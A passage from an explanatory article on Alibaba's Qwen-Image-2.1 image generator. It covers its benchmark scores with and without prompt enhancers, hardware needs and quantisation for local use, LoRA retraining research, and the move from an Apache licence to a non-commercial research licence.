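Zhang and colleagues state that they trained the enhancer without using the benchmark's judge or its requests, either of which could have inflated these gains. Pictures from enhanced prompts also scored higher on HPSv3 and PickScore, two automatic judges from other groups. With the 9B enhancer, the average HPSv3 score rose from 6.38 to 9.87. This is good evidence that rewriting prompts improves the pictures, though it doesn't show whether Alibaba tuned the generator to the benchmark.

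### Comparison with other open-weight models

机器之心 also reported that 2.1 took first place among open-source models. This claim has better support than the one about Google because it holds without an enhancer. 2.1 scores 54.36 without one, 2.30 points ahead of Qwen-Image-2512, the best open-weight model in the May table, and 3.55 points ahead of Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four other generators with and without their enhancers:

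| Generator | Original prompts | 9B enhancer | 397B enhancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-Image-2.1** | 54.36 | 60.28 | 62.17 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 51.07 | 57.81 | 59.10 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 50.52 | 53.05 | 54.38 |
| Krea 2 Turbo | 49.76 | 55.06 | 56.28 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.48 | 51.04 | 51.66 |

Qwen-Image-2.1 leads in every column, by 2.47 to 3.29 points. The two columns with enhancers may favour it, because the enhancers were trained on images it generated. This doesn't affect the column with the original prompts.

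Prompt rewriting can also reverse a ranking. FLUX.2-dev is 0.76 points ahead of Krea 2 Turbo with the original prompts but 2.01 points behind with the 9B enhancer. A table that mixes scores with and without rewriting can therefore rank models in the wrong order, even if every score is accurate. The enhancer would probably help many closed models less if they already rewrite prompts themselves, but Nano Banana 2.0 would need to gain only half a point to overtake Qwen-Image-2.1 again. There is no confirmed test of Nano Banana 2.0 with the enhancer.

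**Swift-Image** is perhaps the closest match to 2.1 in design. It has a 6-billion-parameter single-stream generator, handles both generation and editing, and uses Qwen3-VL as its text encoder. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* presented it in August 2026, a month before 2.1 appeared, so its claimed lead over other open-source models doesn't extend to 2.1. The developers found that a prompt enhancer consistently improved both the full model and a 3-billion-parameter version, especially on tasks that need knowledge, the arrangement of several elements or careful layout, much as with 2.1. Swift-Image's exact scores on Qwen-Image-Bench, with and without rewriting, are unconfirmed.

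**WeLM-Image**, from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, competes more directly with Qwen-Image-2.1. The team reports in *WeLM-Image* (2026), published in November, that its model ranks first on Qwen-Image-Bench among the open-source models it tested. Those include the first Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, but it is unconfirmed whether they include 2.1. The team's speed tests used only Qwen models from 2025, so the quality tests may also have left out 2.1. If they did, the two claims to first place don't conflict, and we don't yet know which model is better. WeLM-Image also needs much more storage because it has 31.7 billion parameters, although it uses only about 5.4 billion of them for each token of the new image.

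Tencent built some of the benefit of prompt rewriting into the generator itself. During one stage of training, the model learns to match this prediction from a teacher:

v = v(c) + h·[v(c′) − v(c)]

Here c is the original prompt and c′ is the enhanced one. At high noise levels h is 1, so the target is the teacher's prediction for the enhanced prompt. At low noise levels h is 0, and the target is the prediction for the original. The student receives only the original prompt, so it learns to plan the layout as if it had been given the enhanced one. It is unconfirmed whether Alibaba did anything similar with 2.1, but an external enhancer still raises the model's score by 5.92 points, so much of the benefit of prompt enhancement is not yet built into the model.

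Scores for the same model from several groups would show how reproducible Qwen-Image-Bench is. The matching scores in Alibaba's two papers don't show this, because the later paper reuses the earlier one's figures. There is no confirmed score for 2.1 on the benchmark from outside Alibaba.

### Human votes

The only confirmed human votes on 2.1's pictures compare enhancers, not image models. Zhang and colleagues had expert annotators look at 500 cases, with 2.1 drawing all the pictures. The annotators decided whether the picture made with the 397B enhancer was better than the alternative, about the same or worse. The net preference is the share of "better" votes minus the share of "worse" votes:

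| Alternative to the 397B enhancer | Its deficit on Qwen-Image-Bench | Net preference for the 397B enhancer |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 7.81 points | 35.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1-PE-32B | 5.04 points | 32.3% |
| ERNIE-Image-PE | 3.47 points | 22.5% |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein PE | 2.27 points | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.07 points | 17.1% |

Rewriting evidently improves the results in people's judgment as well as on the benchmark. In the table, each point of difference on the benchmark corresponds roughly to a net preference of 4.5 to 8.3 percentage points. At that rate, a lead of 0.46 points would mean that people chose 2.1 over Nano Banana 2.0 in only 2 to 4 more cases out of 100 than they chose Nano Banana 2.0 over 2.1. But pictures from two companies' models differ in more ways than pictures from one company's, so a real vote could clearly favor either model.

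Detecting such a small preference would also take many comparisons. If a quarter of them end in a tie, 500 comparisons give a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 3,200 comparisons.

Public voting sites collect that many votes. On Arena, people see two pictures for the same prompt, without the models' names, and pick the better one. The site turns the results into ratings, in which only differences matter. Under the usual formula, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of

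1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons, so a lead of 50 points means winning about 57%. Qwen-Image-2.0 had a rating of 1168 in April 2026. That rating belongs to the predecessor and can't stand in for 2.1, which has different weights. No rating for 2.1 is confirmed on Arena or from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs similar votes.

When Qwen-Image-2.0 launched in February, it came third for generating images from text in blind tests on Alibaba's own voting platform, behind GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, according to The Decoder. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro is also behind both models on Qwen-Image-Bench, so the automatic judge's ranking matches people's votes at least for Alibaba's previous generation.

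The only other evidence on Qwen-Image-2.1 is anecdotal. 机器之心 reported that users with early access praised how well the model followed instructions and how few attempts it needed, but people tend to post their best pictures.

### An outside test with a different result

The only confirmed outside test of 2.1's text-to-image ability is much less favorable. In that test, the GenEval2 comparison mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues found 2.1 about 20 points behind Qwen-Image-2512. On Qwen-Image-Bench, 2.1 scores higher than Qwen-Image-2512, even without an enhancer and even on the Alignment pillar alone, where it leads by 1.87 points.

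The settings may explain part of the 20-point gap. Wu and colleagues turned classifier-free guidance off for 2.1, as the official software intends, and on for Qwen-Image-2512. Both models took twenty denoising steps, so the older model made twice as many passes through its generator. Twenty steps is also half of 2.1's default. But reducing the number of steps usually removes fine detail before whole objects, so the settings alone don't seem enough to explain such a large gap. Running 2.1 on GenEval2 again with forty steps, with and without the 9B enhancer, would show how much of the gap comes from the settings and how much from missing detail in the prompts.

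## Running and retraining the model on one's own hardware

Qwen-Image-2.1's 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, but making a picture also requires a text encoder, an autoencoder and some working memory. The text encoder has 8 billion parameters, which take up another 16 gigabytes. The autoencoder in Qwen-Image-2.0 takes up less than 1 gigabyte, and the one in 2.1 is probably similar. These three parts total about 31 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the RTX 3090, the consumer card that Martindale names.

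Working memory holds intermediate results, and the amount needed grows with the size of the picture. For example, if the autoencoder's decoder keeps 128 numbers for every pixel at some point, that array alone takes 1.1 gigabytes for a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. Reference images take up additional memory because the generator stores their keys and values. The number of denoising steps has almost no effect on memory use, since each step can reuse the memory of the previous one.

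### Offloading

The three networks run one after another, so they don't have to be on the graphics card at the same time. A program can keep them in the computer's ordinary memory and move each one to the card when it is needed. This technique, called offloading, reduces the card's peak memory use from 31 gigabytes to 16 plus working memory, which fits on an RTX 3090.

Qwen's sample code for Turbo loads the whole model onto the graphics card in a two-byte format, so it would probably run out of memory on a 24-gigabyte card. In Diffusers, the usual fix is to leave out the `device_map` setting and call `pipe.enable_model_cpu_offload()` after loading.

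If a card is too small to hold the whole generator, the program can move it onto the card a few layers at a time. Unsloth says its 7.12-gigabyte copy of the generator can run on a card with 6 gigabytes of memory, so part of the copy must always be stored off the card. Moving the layers takes time. At 25 gigabytes per second, transferring 7.12 gigabytes takes about 0.3 seconds, and the program has to repeat this for every pass. Forty passes add about 11 seconds, unless the program transfers the next layers while the card is still computing.

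### Quantisation

Quantisation shrinks the files themselves by storing each parameter less precisely. In a simple version, the program takes a group of weights, finds a scale s, and replaces each weight w with a whole number q:

q = round(w / s), so that w ≈ s·q

With eight bits, q can run from −127 to 127. If the largest weight in the group is 0.254, s is 0.002, and a weight of 0.0513 becomes 26, which stands for 0.052. With four bits, q can only run from −7 to 7, so s is about 0.036. The same weight becomes 1, which stands for 0.036, and the error is about twenty times as large.

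Unsloth limits the damage by keeping the most sensitive layers at higher precision. It publishes eight-bit copies in INT8 and FP8, and smaller copies as GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. INT8 spaces its values evenly, as in the example, while FP8 spaces them more closely near zero than further out.

Unsloth measured the two eight-bit copies with LPIPS, which compares how a trained vision network responds to two pictures and is zero if they are identical. INT8 averaged 0.064, with a worst case of 0.167, while FP8 averaged 0.112, with a worst case of 0.329. INT8 is therefore the better choice, and it is only 0.14 gigabytes larger. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a worse picture, because a tiny error in the first denoising step can move a tree to the left without reducing quality.

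The table shows roughly how much the parts need at each precision:

| Part | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 14 GB | 7.1 to 7.3 GB | about 4 GB |
| Text encoder | 16 GB | about 8 GB | about 5 GB |
| Autoencoder, not quantised | under 1 GB | under 1 GB | under 1 GB |
| **Total** | **about 31 GB** | **about 16 GB** | **about 10 GB** |

*Only the eight-bit generator sizes are published figures. The rest are estimates.*

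*Qwen-Image-2512 GGUF (ShapeLearn Quantized)*, a page for the older model, lists copies of a 7-billion-parameter encoder at 4.8 and 5.1 gigabytes, which is consistent with the estimate for the four-bit encoder.

A 4-gigabyte generator file needs more than 4 gigabytes of memory, as the last column shows. Unsloth's GGUF files contain only the generator, and the encoder alone is larger than 4 gigabytes. Unsloth's general tutorial on GGUF files recommends slightly more total memory than the size of the file. Someone who applies that advice to the 2.1 generator file alone will buy too little memory. Unsloth's guide to 2.1 gives a more realistic figure of 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, which matches the column's total plus a little working memory.

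The guide suggests these starting points, which it calls "estimates, not tested minimums":

| Hardware | Format | Picture size |
|---|---|---|
| Card with 12 to 16 GB | Four-bit GGUF | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| Card with 24 GB | INT8 or FP8 | 512 × 512 |
| Card with 24 GB | Four-bit GGUF | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| No graphics card, 12 to 16 GB of ordinary memory | Four-bit GGUF and encoder | – |
| Apple computer with 12 to 16 GB or more | GGUF | – |

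The guide's surprisingly small starting picture size for 24-gigabyte cards in the eight-bit formats is probably based on keeping a 16-bit text encoder on the card. The encoder, generator and autoencoder together would fill nearly all 24 gigabytes. Offloading the encoder should then allow much larger pictures.

### How fast it runs

Martindale's figure of less than 30 seconds on an RTX 3090 is the only confirmed timing for 2.1 on a consumer card, and it comes without a resolution, a step count or a precision. A rough calculation suggests that it doesn't describe a full-size picture with the default settings. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, so with 4,096 tokens for a 2K picture (the lower of the two counts estimated earlier), forty passes take

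40 × 2 × 7 billion × 4,096 ≈ 2,300 trillion operations

Nvidia rates the RTX 3090 at about 71 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At that speed the passes would take 32 seconds, not counting attention, the text encoder or the decoder, and real programs run slower than the rated speed. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has a quarter of the tokens and would need 8 seconds at the rated speed, so 30 seconds is plausible for that size.

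On data-centre hardware, Wu and colleagues measured 4.08 seconds per picture with Qwen-Image-2512 at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using twenty steps with guidance, or forty passes through the model. They probably ran it on an Nvidia H200, the card they used for training. Qwen-Image-2.1 does about as much work per token and also makes forty passes, so it should take a similar time if it uses as many tokens.

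Quantisation often doesn't make generation faster, since many programs convert the weights back to 16 bits before using them. But it speeds generation up a lot if it makes offloading unnecessary. A computer without a graphics card can run the GGUF files, but much more slowly.

### Software

Unsloth lists Diffusers, stable-diffusion.cpp, ComfyUI and its own desktop program as ways to run its files for 2.1. Diffusers did not include the model in a release until sixteen days after the launch, so early users of that library probably had to install a development version.

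Unsloth's program was limited to text-to-image generation at launch. It also accepts at most 2,048 pixels per side, which is too few for Qwen's widescreen preset of 2,752 by 1,536.

For Turbo, the community collection *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized* by abenzerps includes GGUF files, FP8 files, NVFP4 files (a four-bit format for recent Nvidia cards) and files for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. The text encoders and the autoencoder are again separate downloads.

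### Small add-ons instead of new models

Retraining all of the generator takes far more memory than running it. With the common AdamW optimiser, each parameter needs about 12 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for two running averages. The whole generator therefore needs 84 gigabytes, not counting working memory.

A LoRA avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them:

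W′ = W + s·BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B could be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The rank here is 16, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. Users can adjust s to make the effect stronger or weaker.

People have made many LoRAs for 2.1. The web app *Qwen-Image-2.1-Studio* by xyzanonimous5 lets users choose among LoRAs, including ones for swapping faces and restoring old photos, and accepts one or two reference images. LoRAs for the 2025 Qwen models won't work with 2.1 because their matrices have different shapes. LoRAs for 2.1 may work with Turbo, which has the same architecture, but the results could differ because Turbo's weights are different.

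### Learning from criticism

Wu and colleagues trained a rank-16 LoRA to make Qwen-Image-2.1 follow prompts more exactly. They describe their method, UniEvo-VL, as self-improvement, although the criticism comes from a separate model, a frozen Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, from the same family as Qwen-Image-2.1's text encoder. The training used no human ratings or target images.

Suppose the prompt asks for two red cups. One round works like this:

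1. The generator draws the prompt, and the picture shows three cups.
2. The critic compares the picture with the prompt and reports the extra cup. If it finds nothing wrong, the program skips this prompt.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt to stress that there are exactly two cups.
4. The generator draws the new prompt from the same starting noise, and the critic checks the result against the original prompt. The program keeps the example only if the critic now accepts the picture.
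5. The generator, as the student, starts again from the original prompt. At each of the six noisiest of its twenty steps, a teacher sees the same noisy latent but gets the rewritten prompt. Training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's.

The teacher is a slowly changing average of the student's own earlier versions. The loss at each of the six steps is

ℓ = (Δ² / 2d) · ‖v_student(x, p) − v_teacher(x, p′)‖²

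Here x is the noisy latent, d is the number of values in it, Δ is the step length, and p and p′ are the original and rewritten prompts. The student never receives p′, so it has to learn to draw two cups from the original prompt. Using the noisiest steps makes sense because they determine the layout, including the number of objects.

The researchers tested Qwen-Image-2.1 on GenEval2, which has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each. A vision-language model estimates the probability that the picture meets each requirement, and the score for a prompt is the geometric mean of these probabilities. One unmet requirement therefore lowers the score more than it would with an ordinary average. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

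They repeated the training with three random seeds. The table gives the average score out of 100 and the standard deviation across the seeds. In the last column, the critic can also request a new picture once during the test.

| Training updates | Original prompt only | With one correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 ± 1.0 | 36.9 ± 1.4 |
| 20 | 23.3 ± 2.0 | 39.0 ± 2.7 |
| 60 | 31.9 ± 0.9 | 45.2 ± 1.9 |
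| 100 | 35.7 ± 1.1 | 47.6 ± 1.2 |
| 150 | 40.4 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 1.4 |

The score tripled and rose with every seed, so chance can't explain the gain. It's less clear whether 2.1 learned to do something new. The same method raised Qwen-Image-2512 only from 31.9 to 35.1, and much of 2.1's gain may be recovery from its strangely low starting score.

The scoring model is also a Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, and is closely related to the critic. If both miss the same mistakes, the student can improve its score without fixing them. For Qwen-Image-2512, the share of requirements met also rose when scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 81.5% to 82.8%, but no score for 2.1 from an unrelated judge has been confirmed.

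Two further experiments, both with the second seed, tested which parts of the method matter. One left out the check in step 4. The other replaced the criticism with Qwen's official prompt enhancer, which rewrites the prompt without seeing any picture.

| Training updates | Full method | Without the check | Prompt enhancer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.27 | 13.45 | 13.45 |
| 80 | 36.51 | 33.21 | 21.76 |
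| 100 | 35.31 | 37.27 | 27.26 |
| 140 | 36.86 | 39.43 | 31.82 |
| 150 | 39.37 | 37.94 | 32.39 |

The version with the check finished 1.43 points higher, but the version without it was ahead at updates 100 and 140. With only one seed, this is no real evidence that the check helps 2.1. The check also takes a lot of compute. When the researchers trained Qwen-Image-2512 for GenEval2, only 26% of attempts passed, and 100 updates took 209 GPU-hours, all but 6 of them for collecting examples. The compute needed for 2.1 is unconfirmed.

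Criticism did better than the prompt enhancer throughout, but its lead shrank from nearly 15 points at update 80 to 7 at update 150. So ordinary rewriting accounts for almost three quarters of the final gain, and longer training might have narrowed the gap further.

Someone using 2.1 through a hosted service could have reproduced only the "one correction" column, by sending each picture to a critic and then requesting another. This is slow. With Qwen-Image-2512, a correction round raised the average time per prompt from 4 seconds to 51 on an easier benchmark, mostly because of the critic. Building the improvement into the generator requires access to its predictions for half-finished latents and the ability to change its weights, but an ordinary image service returns only finished pictures.

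### Teaching the model to measure depth

In *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) retrained 2.1 to take a photo and generate an image that a program can convert into distances or object outlines. They wanted to know whether an open-weight model could do what an earlier project, Vision Banana, had done with Google's closed Nano Banana Pro.

To turn a distance of d metres into a colour, they first squeeze it into a number between 0 and 1:

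u = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

The formula converts a distance of 1 metre to 0.17, 4.1 metres to 0.5 and 20 metres to 0.89, so nearby objects get most of the range. Each number corresponds to a point on a path along seven edges of the colour cube, whose corners are black, white and the pure and mixed primary colours. This path has 1,785 distinguishable steps, compared with 255 for shades of grey. One step covers about 8 millimetres at a distance of 4 metres and 18 centimetres at 30 metres. To read a depth map, a program finds the point on the path nearest to each pixel's colour and reverses the formula.

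Outlines are simpler. The instruction can assign a colour to each class, such as one for roads and another for cars, or specify a different colour for each dog. It can also describe one object for the model to paint white on black.

All these tasks share one LoRA of rank 64. Lin and colleagues trained it twice, at different learning rates, for 100,000 updates on 16 GPUs, with about 1.1 million examples at 512 by 512 pixels. They began with a copy of 2.1 that already contained two LoRAs from earlier experiments. The table shows two versions from the run with the lower learning rate:

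| Test | After 17,500 updates | After 100,000 updates | Vision Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor depth (NYUv2) | 0.407 | 0.497 | 0.948 |
| The same, with the scale corrected | 0.921 | 0.926 | – |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 0.355 | 0.298 | 0.699 |
| Described objects (RefCOCOg) | 0.518 | 0.481 | 0.738 |

The depth score is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Each of the other scores is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The comparison with Vision Banana is only approximate because Vision Banana's resolution and sampling settings are not public.

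The open model is clearly worse, but the second row shows that most of its depth error comes from getting the size of the room wrong, not its shape. Multiplying all the distances in a picture by one number, chosen to make their median correct, almost doubles the score. The predicted size also changes with the random seed. Combining ten runs of an earlier version raised its score from 0.348 to 0.516 without further training.

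Lin and colleagues didn't measure whether the retrained model still generates and edits pictures well. They mixed in 5% ordinary editing examples to preserve these abilities, but the few successful edits they show are weak evidence that this worked. They also evaluated different versions of the model on the same tests they report, so the best scores are somewhat optimistic.

Users could ask a hosted image service for a depth map, but without retraining, Qwen-Image-2.1 scored only 0.072 on indoor depth. A company could offer retraining as a service, but outsiders would still need the intermediate weights for much of the work Lin and colleagues did. The researchers tested 42 saved versions and found that as performance on either depth or street scenes improved, performance on the other got worse. They also mixed the weights of several versions in six ways, but every mixture had the same trade-off.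 Their code, data and LoRAs are public, so others can check these results.

Two of their findings are useful to anyone retraining 2.1. In a shorter experiment, training all the weights cut the score for described objects to 0.241, while a LoRA with the same starting point and mix of tasks kept it at 0.489. They also found that error on held-out examples, which is normally used to choose which version to keep, was misleading. In both long runs, versions with a lower error did worse on street scenes, because a wrongly coloured region hardly affects a latent's average error.

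## The change from the Apache licence to a research licence

Anyone can download Qwen-Image-2.1, but Alibaba doesn't allow commercial use without a separate licence. It released the first Qwen-Image under the Apache 2.0 licence. As VentureBeat explained, that licence allows people to use, modify and redistribute a model for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit its makers and include the licence text.

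Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen-Image-Layered and Qwen-Image-2512 are also under Apache 2.0, according to *Modell-News*, an article on the German site KIberblick (Cornelißen, 2026). Qwen-Image-2.1 and Turbo are under the Qwen Research License Agreement, which permits use, copying, distribution and modification "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY" (Section 2). Commercial users have to email Alibaba's Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory to request a licence. The price of a commercial licence is unconfirmed.

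### The terms of the research licence

Only the wording of section 2 is confirmed for the 2.1 licence. The best guide to the other sections is Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), an earlier research licence for Alibaba's language models. Its section 2 is worded a little differently, so other clauses may have changed too. The clauses on ownership, lawsuits and governing law probably haven't changed, since they are almost identical in a later Qwen licence on Hugging Face, which the user jklj077 edited in *Update LICENSE*.

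The 2023 agreement defines "Non-Commercial" as "for research or evaluation purposes only". This is much narrower than the everyday meaning, which would include making a birthday card for a friend. The permission for non-commercial use therefore doesn't cover the card, but it's unclear whether the card is commercial, because the agreement doesn't define commercial use. Another clause requires users to request a separate licence for any use that the agreement doesn't expressly allow, which suggests that the card would need one.

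Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence agreement, mark any files they changed and add an attribution notice. For models under the newer Qwen research licence, Alibaba Cloud provides a one-line notice that names the licence and the copyright holder. These conditions would also apply to compressed copies such as Unsloth's.

People who retrain the model own the changes they make, as long as they comply with the agreement, and can offer those changes under different terms. But they can't give anyone commercial rights to Alibaba's original weights. Someone could therefore sell a LoRA only if the sale itself doesn't count as commercial use of 2.1, and the buyer would still need Alibaba's permission to run it with 2.1 for paid work. Whether a LoRA is a derivative work at all is also debatable, because the file contains only the added weights.

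Under the 2023 agreement, Alibaba doesn't claim ownership of the model's outputs, but it prohibits using them to improve any large language model other than its own and that model's derivatives. It is unconfirmed whether 2.1's licence has this rule, and unclear how the rule would apply to pictures. If it applies, using pictures from 2.1 to train a competitor to a vision-language model such as Qwen3-VL might break it, because a vision-language model is built on a language model and learns from pictures. Using them to train another image generator probably wouldn't.

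The research licence's clause on lawsuits is unusually broad. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the model or its output infringes the user's intellectual property, loses all rights under the agreement. For example, a photographer who uses the model for research and sues a magazine for printing a generated copy of one of her photos would have to stop using the model. Under the Apache licence, someone who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent loses only the patent rights that the licence granted.

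The table compares the two licences. Only the first row is confirmed for 2.1. The other rows rely on the 2023 text of the research licence.

| Point | Research licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Only with a separate licence | Allowed |
| Non-commercial use | Research and evaluation | Any |
| Redistribution | Non-commercial, with the licence, marked changes and an attribution notice | For any purpose, on similar conditions |
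| Retrained versions | Makers own their changes, but the original weights stay non-commercial | Makers own their changes and can sell the result |
| Outputs | Not for improving other large language models | No restriction |
| Lawsuits by the user | A claim of infringement ends all rights | A patent claim ends the patent rights |
| Breach of the terms | Alibaba may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model | No duty to delete |
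| Claims by third parties | The user must defend and compensate Alibaba | The user must compensate the makers only over a warranty or other liability the user chose to offer |
| Governing law | Chinese law, with exclusive jurisdiction for courts in Hangzhou | None specified |

### Four cases

University researchers who want to measure how often 2.1 changes a face during an edit can run the model, retrain it and publish the retrained version with the required notices, because this is research. Their position is less clear if a company pays for the study and plans to use the results in a product. The university's lawyers may also object to compensating Alibaba for third-party claims or to settling disputes in Hangzhou.

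Most people would call making fantasy landscapes for fun non-commercial, but the 2023 definition allows it only if it counts as evaluating the model. Alibaba may have no interest in pursuing hobbyists, but that doesn't give them permission. Other developers avoid this problem. For example, a licence from the Chinese company MiniMax, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, expressly allows personal use free of charge.

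A designer who is paid to make a poster with the model needs a commercial licence, because they are using the model to earn money, even if the client never receives the model itself. Trying the model before deciding whether to buy a licence should count as evaluation.

It is less clear whether the designer could sell a picture she made during such a trial. The 2023 agreement limits what people do with the "Materials", meaning the model and its documentation, and several clauses mention output separately, which suggests that a picture isn't part of the Materials. If so, she might be allowed to sell it later, but Alibaba could argue that the sale shows the trial had a commercial purpose. She can avoid the question by using Qwen-Image-2512, which the Apache licence allows her to use for paid work.

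A company that runs Qwen-Image-2.1 as a paid image service clearly needs a commercial licence. A free service may need one too, because it could still bring in advertising or customers for other products, and serving the public isn't research or evaluation.

A company can use the older models without asking Alibaba for permission. PixVerse, for example, lists the first Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 among the models it uses or references, and cites Apache 2.0 as the basis. To offer 2.1 in the same way, PixVerse would have to negotiate with Alibaba, which sells a competing service.

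Developers have found Alibaba's research licences confusing before. In *License clarity, please*, a discussion of an earlier 1.8-billion-parameter model, computerdarren pointed out that the model's licence allowed only non-commercial use, while according to the project's GitHub page, users didn't need to submit a request for commercial use. Section 2 is now clearer because it forbids commercial use until the user has obtained a licence. Under the 2023 version, commercial users only had to request one.

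### "Open source" and "open-weight"

According to 钛媒体, the Qwen team announced that it was officially open-sourcing 2.1, so it isn't surprising that TechNode and others repeated the term. Many people in AI also call any model they can download "open source".

"Open source" has a stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licences that meet it. One criterion is that a licence must not prevent people from using the program in a particular field, such as business. Apache 2.0 meets the definition, but the Qwen research licence doesn't because it excludes commercial use, even though the weights are published.

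"Open-weight" avoids the problem because it describes only whether people can download the weights. Martindale and gen-ai.news both used this term.

Some people would hesitate to call even the first Qwen-Image open source. One criterion in the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, is whether OSI-approved licences cover the whole project, including the data sources and the training code. Apache-licensed weights alone wouldn't meet it. But for a designer making a poster, who doesn't need the training data, the difference between the Apache licence and the research licence matters much more.

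### How developers reacted

Cornelißen considered the licence more newsworthy than the benchmark scores. He warned that teams using Qwen-Image as their free image model couldn't simply upgrade to 2.1, and suggested that the older, weaker Apache models would remain the practical choice for many. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*, from the French developer site Developpez.com, also reported that some observers had noticed the change. gen-ai.news was less critical and described the arrangement as common among large technology companies.

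These few reports don't show what most developers think. Despite the licence, people have already made compressed copies, LoRAs and research projects based on 2.1. Many of these uses are non-commercial, though, so they are little evidence of how many businesses decided against the model.

The research licence is a step backwards from the much better terms on which Alibaba released the 2025 models, but not from Qwen-Image-2.0, which Yang and colleagues still listed as closed in October 2026. For researchers who wanted to study Alibaba's smaller design, a research licence was a clear improvement on having no weights.

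### Alibaba's paid models and possible motives

Alibaba hasn't given a confirmed reason for the change. A plausible one is that it wants to earn money from its image models, but this is an inference from what it sells and how it licenses its language models.

Alibaba keeps Qwen-Image-2.0 and 3.0 on its own servers. It apparently does the same with Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro, since 杨 mentioned downloadable weights only for Turbo. Alibaba has not confirmed whether it plans to release the weights of any of these three models.

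Under the Apache licence, any cloud company could have hosted Turbo and undercut Alibaba's price without paying for the model's development. The research licence prevents this but still lets researchers test the model and publish improvements that Alibaba might learn from.

Alibaba has shown a similar interest in charging for commercial use of its language models. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that anyone could still download the next Qwen model, but its largest commercial users would have to negotiate an agreement. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* later reported that the 27-billion-parameter model is free for commercial use, while users of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model must move to Alibaba's paid service or negotiate once they reach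 a $50 million threshold. eWeek interpreted the free model as a way to attract customers who might later pay for the larger one.

The terms for 2.1 don't fit this pattern very well. They have no threshold, so a freelance designer needs a licence just as a large company does. A Qwen licence from 2024, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, is less strict and requires a separate licence only for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users. If Alibaba wanted money only from large companies, it could have set a threshold and kept the goodwill of small ones. It may expect significant income from small customers too, or it may have reused a licence it already had. Concerns about rights to the training pictures could also have played a part, but there is no evidence for this.

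A ban on commercial use is unusual, at least among larger Chinese open-weight models. A report on 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters, summarised by China Daily, found none restricted to non-commercial use. Apache 2.0 covered 59% of them, and the similarly permissive MIT licence covered 22%. The report may have missed some restrictions, since the MiniMax licence also has special terms for commercial use. Qwen-Image-2.1 has too few parameters to have been included.

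### Restrictions and safeguards after the download

The 2023 agreement has few rules about what people make with the model. It requires users to obey applicable laws, including export controls, but doesn't list forbidden content such as sexual images of real people or political fakes. A user who breaks the law with the model also breaks the agreement, and Alibaba can end the licence. The Apache licence has no such rule, although its users must still obey the law.

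It is unconfirmed whether 2.1 has a separate acceptable-use policy, a content filter or a provenance mark (a label or hidden signal that identifies a picture as AI-generated). Any of these would be hard to enforce on downloaded copies. Users can leave out a filter if it is a separate program that checks the prompt or the finished picture, and they can leave out a hidden mark if the software adds it after decoding. A mark that the autoencoder produces as part of the picture is harder to avoid, but a skilled user could retrain or replace the decoder.

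Filtering the training pictures is more durable, because a model can't easily draw things that weren't in its training data. Alibaba filtered out inappropriate pictures for Qwen-Image-2.0 and may have done the same for 2.1. But filtering isn't permanent either, since a LoRA trained on a small collection of pictures can add new subjects to a model.

The licence still binds people after they download the weights. Under the 2023 terms, someone who loses the licence has to delete the model. But Alibaba can't switch off a copy on a private computer, and would usually have no way of knowing it exists. It could more easily act against a company that openly sells images made with 2.1, especially one with business in China.

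Alibaba has much more control over hosted models. It can check prompts and pictures on its own servers, mark the pictures before sending them, and close accounts. Customers also accept a separate contract, such as the customer agreement for Qwen Cloud (2026), one of Alibaba's hosted services. That agreement covers access to the services and depends partly on where the customer lives. It is unconfirmed whether 2.1 Pro and Turbo are available on Qwen Cloud, or which filters and marks Alibaba applies to their pictures.
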